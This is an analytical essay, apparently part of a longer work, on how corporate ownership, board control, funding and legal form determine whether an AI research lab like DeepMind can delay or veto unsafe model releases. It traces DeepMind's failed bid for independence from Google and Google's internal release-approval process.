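# How corporate ownership and internal funding shape a research lab's power to stop unsafe products

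## What it takes for a lab inside a company to say no

An industrial research laboratory is a group of scientists and engineers whom a company pays to invent things it can use or sell. Large firms have run such labs for more than a century. The lab's parent company, which owns or controls it, supplies money and equipment on a scale few universities can match and expects products in return. The lab and its parent usually want the same thing, but they conflict when people in the lab conclude that a product is unsafe and the parent wants to sell it anyway.

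Safety autonomy is the ability of a lab, or a safety unit inside it, to delay or stop a release on safety grounds without losing money, staff or leadership as a result. It matters most at the release decision, when someone formally approves a model, drug or device for use outside the lab.

Much of the evidence comes from a few cases. DeepMind is a London AI lab that Google bought in 2014; its successor, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models. Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, and its physicists built the first transistor in 1947. Xerox, the copier company, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. Researchers there built an early personal computer with windows and a mouse, but Xerox never turned it into much of a business. Drug companies, which run their own research and safety units, face an extra constraint because a government regulator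 must approve a new medicine before they may sell it.

### Advice, delay and veto

Suppose a safety team tests a new AI model, finds that it gives usable help with making a weapon, and objects to the release. If the team can only advise, it writes a report, and the product manager can still release the model immediately. If the team can delay the release, the model must wait, perhaps for more tests or the chief executive's signature, but someone in the company can end the delay. If the team has a veto, nobody in the company has the legal or contractual right to override it.

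Policy documents tend to blur these powers. A committee whose approval is "required" appears to have a veto, but it can only delay a decision if the chief executive may approve in its place. Most cases become clear once we know who can override the objector and what the objector loses if that happens.

Finding out whether anyone can override a lab's refusal means checking every level of the company, up to the ultimate parent. A subsidiary's board may have final authority over its own staff, but a parent company may be able to replace that board. A lab's safety autonomy also depends on what objectors lose by refusing, and this can differ sharply from what their formal power would suggest. A safety chief who uses a true veto once and then loses half the department has little safety autonomy, while a team that can only delay a product may have a good deal of it if its budget and leaders are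 secure.

### The parent's levers

A parent company seldom has to break a rule to override a lab's objection, because it usually controls what the lab needs to operate. Its most direct power is to appoint and remove the lab's leaders. In the UK, section 168 of the Companies Act, *Resolution to remove director* (2023), lets shareholders dismiss a director by a simple majority vote, "notwithstanding anything in any agreement" between the director and the company. The director may be owed compensation but still has to leave. LegalVision's *How Do I Appoint or Remove a Company Director in the UK?* explains that removal requires 28 days' notice and a meeting, and cannot be done by written resolution. An objecting director might therefore be able to delay the parent for about a month.

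Financial pressure is slower and harder to trace. A parent company can accept a lab's refusal in March, then cut the safety team's budget in the autumn and give some other reason. If the lab's revenue comes from other companies in the same group, as DeepMind's does, the parent controls its customers as well as its budget. The parent can also apply pressure through compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. A lab that wants three more weeks of safety tests needs chips to run them on, and the parent can assign those chips to another team.

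A researcher's employment contract determines who can dismiss them, set their pay or move them to another project. If the contract is with the parent company, the lab's managers cannot promise to protect a researcher who objects. If the parent also owns the lab's model and stores it on its own servers, the lab cannot withhold the model and can only decline to help. The parent usually owns the sales channel too, so it can use engineers from elsewhere in the group to put the product into an app or phone that the lab does not run.

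A carve-out, or written exception to the parent's ordinary control, can remove one of these means of control and leave the others in place. The Chartered Governance Institute's *Directors’ general duties under the Companies Act 2006* recommends a clear schedule of the matters that only the company's board, or a subsidiary's board, may decide. A group could use such a schedule to reserve decisions about releasing powerful AI models for the lab's board. That would stop a product manager from going around the board, but it would do little against a parent that chooses the board's members.

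### Four legal forms

How easily a parent can use these levers depends partly on the lab's legal form.

| Form | Whom its leaders answer to | Simplest way past a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Division of the parent | The parent's managers; it has no board of its own | Give an order, or appoint a new head |
| Wholly owned subsidiary (a separate company whose shares all belong to the parent) | A board that the parent appoints | Replace the directors |
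| Part-owned company | A board with duties to all shareholders, including the minority | Outvote the minority, while treating it fairly |
| Independent company with a few investors | A board on which investors often sit | Withhold the next round of money |

The law changes more when a parent company goes from full to partial ownership of a lab than when it turns a division into a subsidiary. In one Delaware case, the oil company ARCO owned 80.1 percent of a chemicals maker, according to the Delaware Courts, and wanted to sell it. A minority shareholder sued the chemicals maker's directors. According to LexPlug's summary of *McMullin v. Beran*, the suit should have gone ahead because the shareholder had plausibly alleged that the board rushed and put ARCO's need for immediate cash ahead of the minority's interests. The ruling gives directors of a part-owned lab a legal reason to resist their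 main owner. But it protects the minority shareholders' financial interests, and they may want a fast release as much as the parent does.

Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, may offer a test of what it takes for a lab inside a company to say no. Koopman (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation* that Isomorphic was in talks to raise money at a valuation of up to $50 billion. Its board would owe fair treatment to any outsiders who bought shares.

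Independent labs also depend on their funders, as DeepMind's early years show. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a commentary that draws on a biography of the co-founder Demis Hassabis, recounts that the investor Peter Thiel received nearly half of the company for $2.3 million, and that in 2013 a representative of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing provided $13.6 million of a $25 million round. According to the commentary, Hassabis grew tired of repeatedly proving the company's worth to investors and came to prefer Google as an owner. The commentary is second-hand, so the exact sums deserve some caution, but the general point does not depend on them. A lab that must raise money every year or two from a handful of people gives those people a say in its decisions, whatever its articles of association (its internal rulebook) provide.

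### Whom a subsidiary's directors must serve

A separate company has directors with legal duties, but in a wholly owned subsidiary those duties mostly weigh against stopping a dangerous product.

In Delaware, where many American companies (including Google) are incorporated, the directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are obligated only to manage it "in the best interests of the parent and its shareholders" (*Anadarko Petroleum Corp. v. Panhandle Eastern Corp.*, Delaware Supreme Court, 1988).

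In 1986, Panhandle, a gas pipeline company, was about to distribute the shares of its subsidiary Anadarko to Panhandle's own shareholders. On 30 September, the day before the handover, Anadarko's board met to vote on new contracts that favoured Panhandle. Anadarko's general counsel warned that the contracts were unfair and that approving them would breach a duty to the future shareholders. Two directors protested, but the other three, who included Panhandle's chief executive and its chairman, approved the contracts 3–2. The general counsel could only advise, and the parent's people could outvote the two dissenters. The three then resigned, and a new board unanimously cancelled the contracts. Anadarko went to court and lost, because on the day of the vote its directors had owed their loyalty to Panhandle alone.

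In English law, by contrast, directors owe their duties to the company, and the company can sue them, as Southgate explains in *Company law and corporate governance*. Under the *Companies Act 2006, Section 172* (2006), a director must act in the way they believe in good faith is most likely to promote the company's success "for the benefit of its members as a whole". The members are the shareholders, and a wholly owned subsidiary has only one, its parent. The director must also "have regard" to other things, such as the long-term consequences of a decision, its effect on the community and the company's reputation. Directors consider these as part of serving the shareholder, and the duty to consider them gives the public no claim of its own.

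The duty still leaves directors room to refuse. Under the government's explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006), directors decide what counts as success, so long as they act in good faith. A director who honestly concluded that an unsafe model would ruin the parent's reputation within a year could lawfully vote against it, but the parent could lawfully remove that director afterwards.

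Two limits on the parent's power are firmer. If the subsidiary becomes insolvent, its creditors' interests displace the shareholder's. The parent's wishes also do not excuse lawbreaking. In Delaware, a director who intends to break the law acts in bad faith, according to Akin Gump's *Duties of Controlling Stockholders* (2012). These limits help someone who objects to a product on safety grounds only when the product threatens to bankrupt the subsidiary or a statute already forbids its release.

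The most promising exception is for companies with a purpose other than their shareholders' benefit. Section 172 requires directors to pursue that purpose, so a lab's articles could put safe development ahead of profit. Its founders could even entrench the clause to make it harder to change. But ACCA, the accountants' professional body, points out that entrenchment never prevents a change that all the members agree to. The parent is the only member of a wholly owned lab, so a safety purpose in the lab's articles binds the directors only until the parent removes it.

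### DeepMind's legal board after the sale

Public filings show who held these legal powers at DeepMind. Companies House's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* records changes to the board of the original British company. On 24 January 2014, all three founders (Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) left the board, along with two investors, Jaan Tallinn and Luke Nosek, and an executive, Bart Swanson. Three new directors joined the same day.

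One was Kenneth Yi, an attorney who gave Google's California headquarters as his address. Less than four weeks earlier, on 30 December 2013, he had signed a letter as Google's corporate counsel and assistant secretary, which the US securities regulator published (SEC, 2014). The second, Graham Law, listed his occupation as corporate director and gave the address of Google's Dublin offices. The third, Daniel Brunton, was a solicitor. He shared a London address with DeepMind's new company secretary, the firm Taylor Wessing Secretaries, so he was probably an outside lawyer from Taylor Wessing. The register does not record employers, so the addresses are the main evidence of who Law and Brunton worked for. None of the three was a researcher by occupation.

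Brunton left in 2016. Ronan Harris and later Valentine Bohan, both at the same Dublin address, took Law's place. In November 2025 the two directors were Bohan and Yi, and no founder had returned to the board. Comptrack's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, a copy of register data, lists DeepMind Holdings as the owner of all the shares, with the right to appoint and remove directors. That company's board looks much the same, with Companies House's *DEEPMIND HOLDINGS LIMITED* listing a regional controller in Dublin and Yi as its directors.

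DeepMind does not employ its researchers. In *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement for 2024, DeepMind's directors report that the workforce is directly employed by other companies in the group headed by Alphabet, Google's parent since 2015. They do not name those companies, and the statement does not show who employed the staff in 2014. They describe DeepMind's business as providing research and development services to the rest of the group. Google UK, an ordinary national subsidiary, describes part of its business in almost the same words.

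Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive throughout and was in charge of daily matters, but chief executive is a management post. Hogan Lovells' *Directors’ duties under the Companies Act 2006* notes that a private company's constitution normally gives the running of the business to its directors, who may delegate that work. DeepMind's 2024 statement records that its directors did so. Management takes the operational decisions and reports to Alphabet's board, which is also where DeepMind's directors get their information. The directors can take back the authority they delegated. Any protection that the founders won in the terms of the 2014 sale had to rest on something other than seats on DeepMind's board.

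In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Alphabet was reorganising DeepMind and that Hassabis was giving up the role of chief executive. He became chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to 杨 (2026) in *DeepMind 重组*, while Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and Alphabet. DeepMind no longer has a chief executive of its own. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported the change alongside delayed models and a string of senior departures. The episode shows that the parent company could redefine the lab's top job, but that background is commercial, and the episode is not evidence that anyone was penalised for refusing something on safety grounds.

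### Where a power to refuse could come from

Hassabis ran DeepMind for twelve years without a seat on its legal board, so influence in a lab must depend on more than formal rights. There are four main views about where a lab's power to refuse comes from. One is that a lab needs its own board, money and legal form, because a parent company that holds all three can undo any promise. A rival view is that people worried about a product can do more for safety from inside the company, where they can shape the product long before anyone has to block it. Others argue that only an outside authority, such as a regulator or a court, can make an internal refusal hold. The last view is that the power lies with staff who can threaten to leave and whom the parent cannot easily replace.

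## The view that a lab needs its own board, money and legal form

Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis spent about six years trying to move DeepMind out of Google's control while keeping Google's money. DeepMind was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. If it succeeded, Google would both profit enormously and decide whether the result was safe to use. The founders thought no single company should do both. Even a well-meaning owner in that position can misjudge safety, because in every doubtful case it earns more by deciding to sell.

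Suleyman supported this view most firmly, and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, offered money to support it. Hassabis held it until about 2019, then came to think that influence inside Google mattered more. Even if everyone at Google acts in good faith, executives leave and their successors may not feel bound by old promises, so a safeguard that relies on trusting the parent may not outlast the people who agreed to it. On this view, a lab therefore needs a board that the parent cannot replace, money that the parent cannot withhold and a legal form that gives the parent no controlling vote.

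Hassabis's own plan for handling AGI required some independence from Google. According to *Supremacy*, Olson's (2025) history of DeepMind and its rival OpenAI, he intended to stop improving DeepMind's models once AGI was close and bring in the world's best mathematicians and scientists to work out how to control them. Suleyman thought this relied too much on mathematics and too little on people governing the technology. But even this plan depended on someone at DeepMind being able to halt the work when it was worth most to Google.

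### Six years of talks

Much of the public record of the talks comes from two writers. Olson broke the story in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 and returned to it in *Supremacy*, so the article and the book are not independent sources. For *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, Mallaby (2026) drew on more than thirty hours of conversation with him and on Suleyman, by then his estranged co-founder. Hassabis and Suleyman both had reasons to tell the story in their own way. The writers agree on the outline, but several of the dates and sums have only one source.

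When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. The board met in August 2015 at the California headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Olson, who dates the meeting to about a year after the sale, lists ten attendees: DeepMind's three founders; Google's Larry Page, Sundar Pichai and top lawyer Kent Walker; and four outsiders. The outsiders were Musk, Hoffman, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and Peter Dayan, who had supervised Hassabis's postdoctoral research.

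The meeting went smoothly, but soon afterwards Google told the founders that it no longer wanted the board. It said that some members had conflicts of interest and that the arrangement was legally unworkable. Some members suspected that Google simply did not want to give up a lucrative technology.

Google had a point about the conflicts, since Musk was planning to support other AI projects and had helped to found OpenAI by the end of the year. But Google could have replaced him and kept the board. It is unclear what happened to the board afterwards. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019) cites a source who said all three founders were on an ethics board that still existed, while Olson maintains that the promised board never came about.

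In its place, Google offered the founders more independence. It was about to reorganise under Alphabet, and executives said the group's units would have their own budgets, accounts and boards, and perhaps outside investors. Verily, a life-sciences unit, became a separate company under this scheme. DeepMind did not, though in 2016 its founders were still preparing for it to become an "Alphabet company" that reported its own profits and losses. Suleyman set up a division to look for commercial uses of AI in health care, energy and robotics. About twenty other researchers worked to improve Google's own products, such as YouTube recommendations and advertising. One of Olson's sources said Google had promised DeepMind half the money these improvements brought in.

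Google then withdrew the offer, in November 2016 according to Mallaby. Olson says it did so because AI, and DeepMind with it, had become too important to Google's business.

The founders planned to collect $5 billion in pledges from outsiders, and Hoffman was ready to commit $1 billion. Mallaby is the only source for both figures. The $5 billion would have been more than seven times what Google had paid for DeepMind, but Google owned all the shares and could not have been forced to sell. The pledges could still have helped in the negotiations by showing that DeepMind might survive without Google's money.

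Mallaby also reports that Pichai made a counter-proposal in 2017 to split the lab. It was hard to see where to divide it, because the AGI research that the founders most wanted to protect was also a large part of what made DeepMind valuable to Google.

In May 2017 Hassabis and Suleyman took more than 300 employees to a hotel in Scotland and told them DeepMind would separate from Google. The staff were delighted. Their managers asked them to keep the plan, Project Mario, secret even inside the company. Olson reports that employees sometimes called it "watermelon", and that some managers advised them not to discuss it on Gmail, which Google runs.

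The founders came closest to success with a term sheet, which sets out the intended terms of a deal. Google signed one that promised DeepMind $15 billion over ten years, which Olson described on the podcast *Keen On America* as "a kind of endowment". In her book, she attributes the terms to one person who knew the agreement. The date is less certain. Mallaby's chronology puts the signing in 2018, whereas Olson recounts it before the Scottish retreat in her book and after it in her interview. Hassabis was reportedly encouraged that Pichai had signed the term sheet himself, but it was not legally binding.

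The founders hired investment bankers and two London law firms to plan the separation, and for the next few years DeepMind's leaders kept telling staff that it was six months away. The founders wanted a safeguard that didn't depend on trust, but to get it they were trusting one executive. Page was their best ally, with a close bond with Hassabis and a shared interest in AGI. He handed Google to Pichai in 2015 and Alphabet in 2019, and Olson doubts that Pichai had much wish to help one of Google's most valuable units leave.

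The talks ended in April 2021. Hassabis announced this to staff on a video call, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarizes the Journal's story. He added that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) identified the board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council. DeepMind told The Verge that it had explored various structures over the years and had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". Olson said in her interview that she assumed, but did not know, that Pichai had decided to end the talks.

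### A board of nine

Olson gives the fullest description of the company the founders had in mind, which they called a "global interest company" and compared to a United Nations agency. Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg would sit on its operating board, along with Page, Pichai and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin. Three independent commercial directors would fill the remaining seats, and the board would decide by majority vote.

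A decision would need five of the nine directors' votes. If DeepMind's three directors opposed a release and Alphabet's three favoured it, each side would need two of the three independent directors. DeepMind's directors would therefore have no veto of their own. Alphabet would lose its power to replace the whole board, but it would need to persuade only two independents. Control of the company would depend on who chose the independent directors.

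| Who appoints the three independents | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | Alphabet can expect up to six friendly votes |
| DeepMind's founders | The founders can expect up to six |
| Both sides, by agreement | Neither side starts ahead, but either can keep a seat empty |
| The independents themselves | Neither side starts ahead, but nobody else can correct a bad choice |

The power to remove directors matters as much as the power to appoint them. If Alphabet could dismiss an independent director at any time, that director would cast every vote knowing it, even if the founders had made the appointment. Fixed terms, with dismissal only for misconduct, would give directors more protection.

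An empty seat would leave eight directors voting, and the board could tie at four to four if the two remaining independents split. The tie would block a release that needed the board's approval, but not one that could go ahead unless the board objected. Many English companies give the chair a casting vote, which would let the chair's side decide. A lab that wants the power to stop a release should therefore have rules that count silence or deadlock as a refusal.

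The plan also included six trustees, separate from the operating board, who would hold DeepMind to its social and ethical mission. DeepMind would publish their names and decisions. The founders approached Barack Obama, Al Gore and a former director of the CIA, and one of Olson's sources said several candidates accepted. Ignoring a public warning from such prominent people would have embarrassed Google. But the trustees could only advise unless the company's rules let them overrule the operating board.

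### A company without shareholders

The legal form under discussion was a company limited by guarantee, which many British charities use. It has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small fixed sum if the company fails.

This form removes the shareholder's vote, but its members can vote directors out as shareholders can. Alphabet could remove the board as easily as before if it were the only member, but it would lose that power if the six trustees were the members. The founders would then need a fair way to choose new trustees.

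Olson, however, describes a non-profit in which Google would keep some of the shares, and a company limited by guarantee cannot issue shares. Perhaps the lawyers planned to use more than one company, or the design changed between drafts. As a part-owner, Google might have had voting rights and could have objected if the company neglected Google's interests.

A drawback of a company limited by guarantee is that it has no shares to sell to investors or give to staff, so it depends more heavily on grants, loans and sales than an ordinary start-up does. DeepMind's employees had been receiving Google stock, and the new company would have needed another way to match it. DeepMind would have been free of Google's shareholder votes but more dependent on the money Google had promised.

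### Guaranteed money and a licence

The $15 billion grant worked out at $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss, which The Verge put at £477 million, or about $660 million. A binding commitment would have stopped Google from cutting DeepMind's budget to punish a refusal.

Much would have depended on the conditions attached to the money. If Google could suspend payments when DeepMind missed research targets, for example, it would have kept some of its financial power. A fixed sum also buys less as research becomes more expensive. Hodson gives a loss of £282 million for 2017, so DeepMind's losses grew by about 30 percent a year over the next two years. At that rate, a flat $1.5 billion would have fallen short by 2023.

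Money also does not guarantee computing power. DeepMind trained its models on Google's machines. An independent DeepMind could have tried to buy capacity from another cloud company, but moving large research projects takes time. To prevent Google from using this dependence as leverage, the founders would have needed a separate contract that reserved chips for DeepMind and set out when Google could take them back.

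In return, the licence would give Alphabet the exclusive right to use DeepMind's inventions to improve Google's search engine, while DeepMind would spend most of its resources on problems such as drug discovery and climate change. If DeepMind owned its models and only licensed them, it could hold back a new one it considered unsafe, because Google could no longer take the model from its own servers and put it into a product.

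But a licence can also give that power away in advance. If it automatically covered every future model useful for search, there would be little DeepMind could refuse to supply. Because the licence was exclusive, DeepMind could not sell the same technology to another search company, so Google would remain its only customer for that work. Google would also still own the search engine, phones and other products through which most people would use the technology.

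DeepMind's employees also saw a problem with enforcement. Suleyman wanted the rules on Google's use of the technology to be legally binding, but Olson reports that neither he nor the other managers could explain how this would work. Staff wondered whether DeepMind could sue if Google used its AI for military purposes, and got no clear answer. Managers asked some of them to draft guidelines against using the technology for human-rights abuses or "bad" purposes in general. Nobody could say exactly what "bad" covered, and a court can enforce a ban on a specific use far more easily than a ban on doing harm.

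### Why Google refused

Google had strong reasons to keep DeepMind. AI was becoming central to its search engine and advertising, and the company hoped AI tools would attract customers to its cloud business, which was still small. DeepMind's founders were planning to leave when their Go-playing program, AlphaGo, beat the world's top-ranked player in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017, weeks before the Scottish retreat. Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's chairman, used the event to recommend Google's AI software to China's big internet companies.

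Google had also paid for DeepMind's research, having bought the company for about $650 million and covered its losses ever since. It told DeepMind that a non-profit structure made no sense after so much spending. Alphabet's directors answer to shareholders, who could fairly have asked why Alphabet should give up control of a valuable technology and pay another $15 billion to the people leaving with it.

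According to people familiar with the talks, Alphabet executives, including finance chief Ruth Porat, also objected that DeepMind's only customer was Google, whereas Google's self-driving car unit, now Waymo, could expect to find its own customers. Separating DeepMind would have left Google paying for a supplier it could not direct.

Google also has a safety argument for keeping control. If a DeepMind model harmed someone through a Google product, Google would face the lawsuits and the regulators. A company has good reason to want control over risks it will have to answer for, and to hesitate before giving that control to people who cannot yet explain when they would refuse a release.

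These are sound business reasons for Google's decision, but they also support the founders' original worry. The more Google's income depended on AI, the more it would lose by holding back a product, and the less willing it would be to let anyone else hold one back. Verily became a separate company, but DeepMind, which mattered more to Google's main business, did not. If this pattern is general, labs can most easily win independence before their parent considers them valuable. DeepMind's founders probably had their strongest position before the sale, when Facebook was also bidding and they could still walk away.

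### Would independence have made DeepMind safer?

The new company was never formed, so nobody can say how it would have behaved. The reported arguments with Google were about who should control future AGI, not about a particular product that DeepMind wanted to stop. They are therefore good evidence of how a parent company can keep control, but weak evidence that an independent DeepMind would have been more cautious.

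Olson raises the possibility that the founders mainly wanted to keep control of their invention. She points out that when DeepMind had nearly a thousand employees, fewer than a dozen worked on ethics. The company publicly said the team would grow to 25 people within a year, but it reached only 15. A former manager blamed this on the leaders' preoccupation with leaving Google. Olson treats ethics as separate from research on preventing AI catastrophes, so the figures do not show how much DeepMind invested in safety overall. Still, the effort to build a better structure seems to have distracted DeepMind from work it could have done under the existing one.

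An independent DeepMind would still have been racing OpenAI, and its three founders would still have wanted to reach AGI first. A separate board can protect a lab from its parent's commercial interests without restraining the lab's own ambitions. The nine-seat design partly addressed this, because the founders could not win a vote alone either. But the independent directors would have had to be willing to stop DeepMind as well as Google, which would have been hard if they relied on the lab's own scientists to explain the risks.

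After the reorganisation of August 2026, a Google spokesperson said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). An engineer told Fortune that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. DeepMind had made a similar claim in 2021, when the talks failed. Neither statement gave DeepMind a board, a budget or a contract that Google could not change.

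Jeff Dean, who had worked at Google for 27 years, is trying the founders' approach outside Google. In August 2026 he announced Discovery Loop, which Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes as an independent public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. Several senior Google researchers are joining him. The company will have its own legal form from the start, but it will still depend on Google as an investor and as its cloud computing provider.

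## The view that safety is better served from inside the company

Around 2019, while talks about DeepMind leaving Google continued, Hassabis stopped believing that a separate board would make DeepMind's work safe. He thought a board might fail in the crisis it was created to handle, and that rules written years in advance would probably set the wrong limits. He came to think he could do more as a trusted insider who helped Google's leaders decide each case as it arose.

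Outside directors usually meet a few times a year and learn about a lab from the people they supervise. Suppose a lab discovers, a week before launch, that its new model is good at breaking into computer networks. The directors would have only days to understand the test results, judge whether the proposed safeguards work and confront the parent company. Someone who had followed the model since its training began would already know most of what the directors would have to learn.

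DeepMind's own safety rules show how quickly written rules become outdated. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs how Google tests its most advanced models for severe risks, went through four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. Google added large-scale manipulation of people to the list of risks only in 2025, so a contract drafted during the spin-out talks might well have omitted it. But a company that can revise its rules quickly can also weaken them. In February 2025 Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

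An insider can also act earlier. The head of the lab can decide how long testing lasts and which safeguards engineers build, while a board that votes on a finished model can do little more than accept or refuse it. If the testing and safeguards work, the lab seldom needs to refuse a model. But the insider's influence depends on the chief executive's trust, and a lab head who keeps objecting to profitable launches may lose that trust. He therefore has a reason to keep postponing his objections until a more serious case arises.

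### Google's case against outside overseers

Google preferred insiders for a different reason, which was that outside overseers have interests of their own, as Musk did on DeepMind's safety board. Google tried outside oversight again in 2019, this time for all its AI work, and abandoned it after nine days.

Walker (2019) announced Google's new council on 26 March in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Piper (2019) reported in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* that the council's eight members were due to meet four times that year. Google wanted their advice on subjects such as facial recognition and biased algorithms, according to TIME, but gave them no power over its products.

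Mobile World Live reported that one member, the academic Alessandro Acquisti, resigned within a week because he did not think the council was the right forum. Another member, Kay Coles James, was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google employees petitioned for her removal over her views on immigration and LGBTQ rights. Some commentators also objected to a member from a drone company with links to the US military. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had started work.

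The episode supports Google's argument less than it might seem to, because the council never met and nobody found out whether its members would have put their own interests first. Google had also chosen the members, and most of the anger was about those choices. Android Police's *Google disbands its AI advisory board before it even starts work* (2019) suggested that Google wanted a spread of political views to head off complaints from conservatives. An internal committee avoids that kind of public fight over membership, but insiders have interests too, including their careers and their Google stock.

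### The merger with Google Brain

In April 2023 Google gave Hassabis a much larger role in the company. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that DeepMind would merge with Brain, a research team that had developed within Google. As chief executive of the combined lab, Hassabis would lead development of Google's most capable general AI systems, which would power its next generation of products.

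For anyone who believes in working from the inside, this was a great success. A founder who had worried for years about the arrival of AGI now ran the Google project most likely to produce it, and had Google's computing power to use. An independent DeepMind would have had no say over what Brain built.

But Hassabis's authority had limits. Dean became Google's chief scientist, reporting to Pichai rather than to Hassabis, and took charge of the most critical technical projects, beginning with a series of models that could handle several kinds of data. The announcement did not give Hassabis the right to hold back a model against Pichai's wishes.

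The merger also gave Hassabis more reason not to slow a model down, even though he had fewer people to persuade before he could do so. If the old DeepMind objected to a Google product, it was mostly criticising someone else's launch. After 2023, Hassabis would be delaying his own launch and would have to explain to Pichai why the products that depended on it were late.

### How Google approves a model

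Google describes its release process in two main documents, its safety framework and its *Progress Report* (2026). Its staff test each new model, and a forum at DeepMind approves the release. Three councils advise on wider questions of risk.

| Body | Who sits on it | Whom it answers to | Power over a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation teams | Google staff, with outside testers for some models | Not stated | Supply the evidence |
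| Launch Review forum | Not stated | Not stated | Approves model releases, so it can at least delay one |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Co-chairs Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility; other members not stated | Not stated, but both chairs are DeepMind executives | Advice |
| AGI Safety Council | Led by Shane Legg; other members not stated | Not stated, but Legg is a DeepMind executive | Advice |
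| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, unnamed | Alphabet's board and management | Advice |

Before Google releases a new frontier model outside the company, staff check it for "critical capability levels". These are abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards, such as giving people with modest resources real help with a biological attack. The April 2026 version of the framework added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable.

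If the model reaches a critical level, staff add safeguards, assess the risk that remains and write a safety case, a structured argument that this risk is acceptable. The release can go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" agrees. For small private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, the same unnamed function can accept the risk without a full assessment.

When staff judge the remaining risk, they may consider what other companies' models can already do. If a rival has released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google's own release adds less danger, and reviewers can count that in its favour. This reasoning makes sense for a single launch, but if every lab follows it, they will all end up with the safety standard of the least careful lab.

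Google sometimes brings in outside testers before releasing a model. For Gemini 3, released in November 2025, it gave early access to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent testers such as Apollo Research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the risks the company considered, including cyberattacks and weapons. Outside testers can warn Google about what they find, but under its published process they have no vote on the release.

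The decision to release a model belongs to DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which Google says "approves model releases". Other reviewers assess the apps that Google builds on a model, so they could still hold up a particular product. The forum can delay a model by withholding approval. It has a veto only if nobody else, including Pichai, can approve the release instead, and Google has not said publicly whether anyone can.

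The framework also does not identify the forum as its "appropriate governance function", although it may well be. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, criticises the one-paragraph governance section for leaving out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews DeepMind's research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. Google writes those principles and can change them, as it did when it removed the weapons pledge, so the council does not control the standard it applies. The AGI Safety Council focuses on extreme risks from future systems and recommends safety measures (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025, *Taking a responsible path to AGI*).

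The AGI Futures Council has the most powerful members. The Google senior managers and Alphabet directors on it could presumably stop a launch in their ordinary jobs, but the council only makes recommendations. It also covers a broad range of subjects, including technical safety, scientific "moonshots" and international standards. If any of Alphabet's independent directors are members, the council includes some people from outside management, but they have a duty to Alphabet's shareholders.

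Google names the leaders of two advisory bodies but nobody on the forum that approves models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the people who approve a model also have to meet its launch date.

### Has anyone inside Google stopped a launch?

The clearest public example of a safety delay came in late 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro but held back Deep Think, a version with stronger reasoning, for further safety testing (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #66*). Nothing suggests that a safety team had to force this on unwilling managers. The delay was also a fairly small sacrifice for Google, because the main model was already available.

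There is no public case of DeepMind's reviewers stopping a model outright, or of Google's management overruling them. Gemini 3.5 Pro, the best-known late model of 2026, missed three release deadlines, but the engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritize coding.

Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without the public report on the model's abilities and limits that it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before. A spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that August accusing the lab of breaking its safety commitments. The episode shows that Google could release a model before giving outsiders its account of the risks, but it does not show that anyone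 ignored a safety objection.

The small number of public refusals is hard to interpret. If insiders fix problems early, they would rarely have to block a finished model, and Google would have little reason to publicise it when they did. But the record would look much the same if the insiders had no influence. Supporters of this view therefore have to ask the public to trust Google's process, and Hassabis and Suleyman had once hoped to make that trust unnecessary.

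### When the insider moves

Hassabis gave up the chief executive's post in August 2026, which also tested this view because it depended so heavily on him. His successor, Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai and oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app teams.

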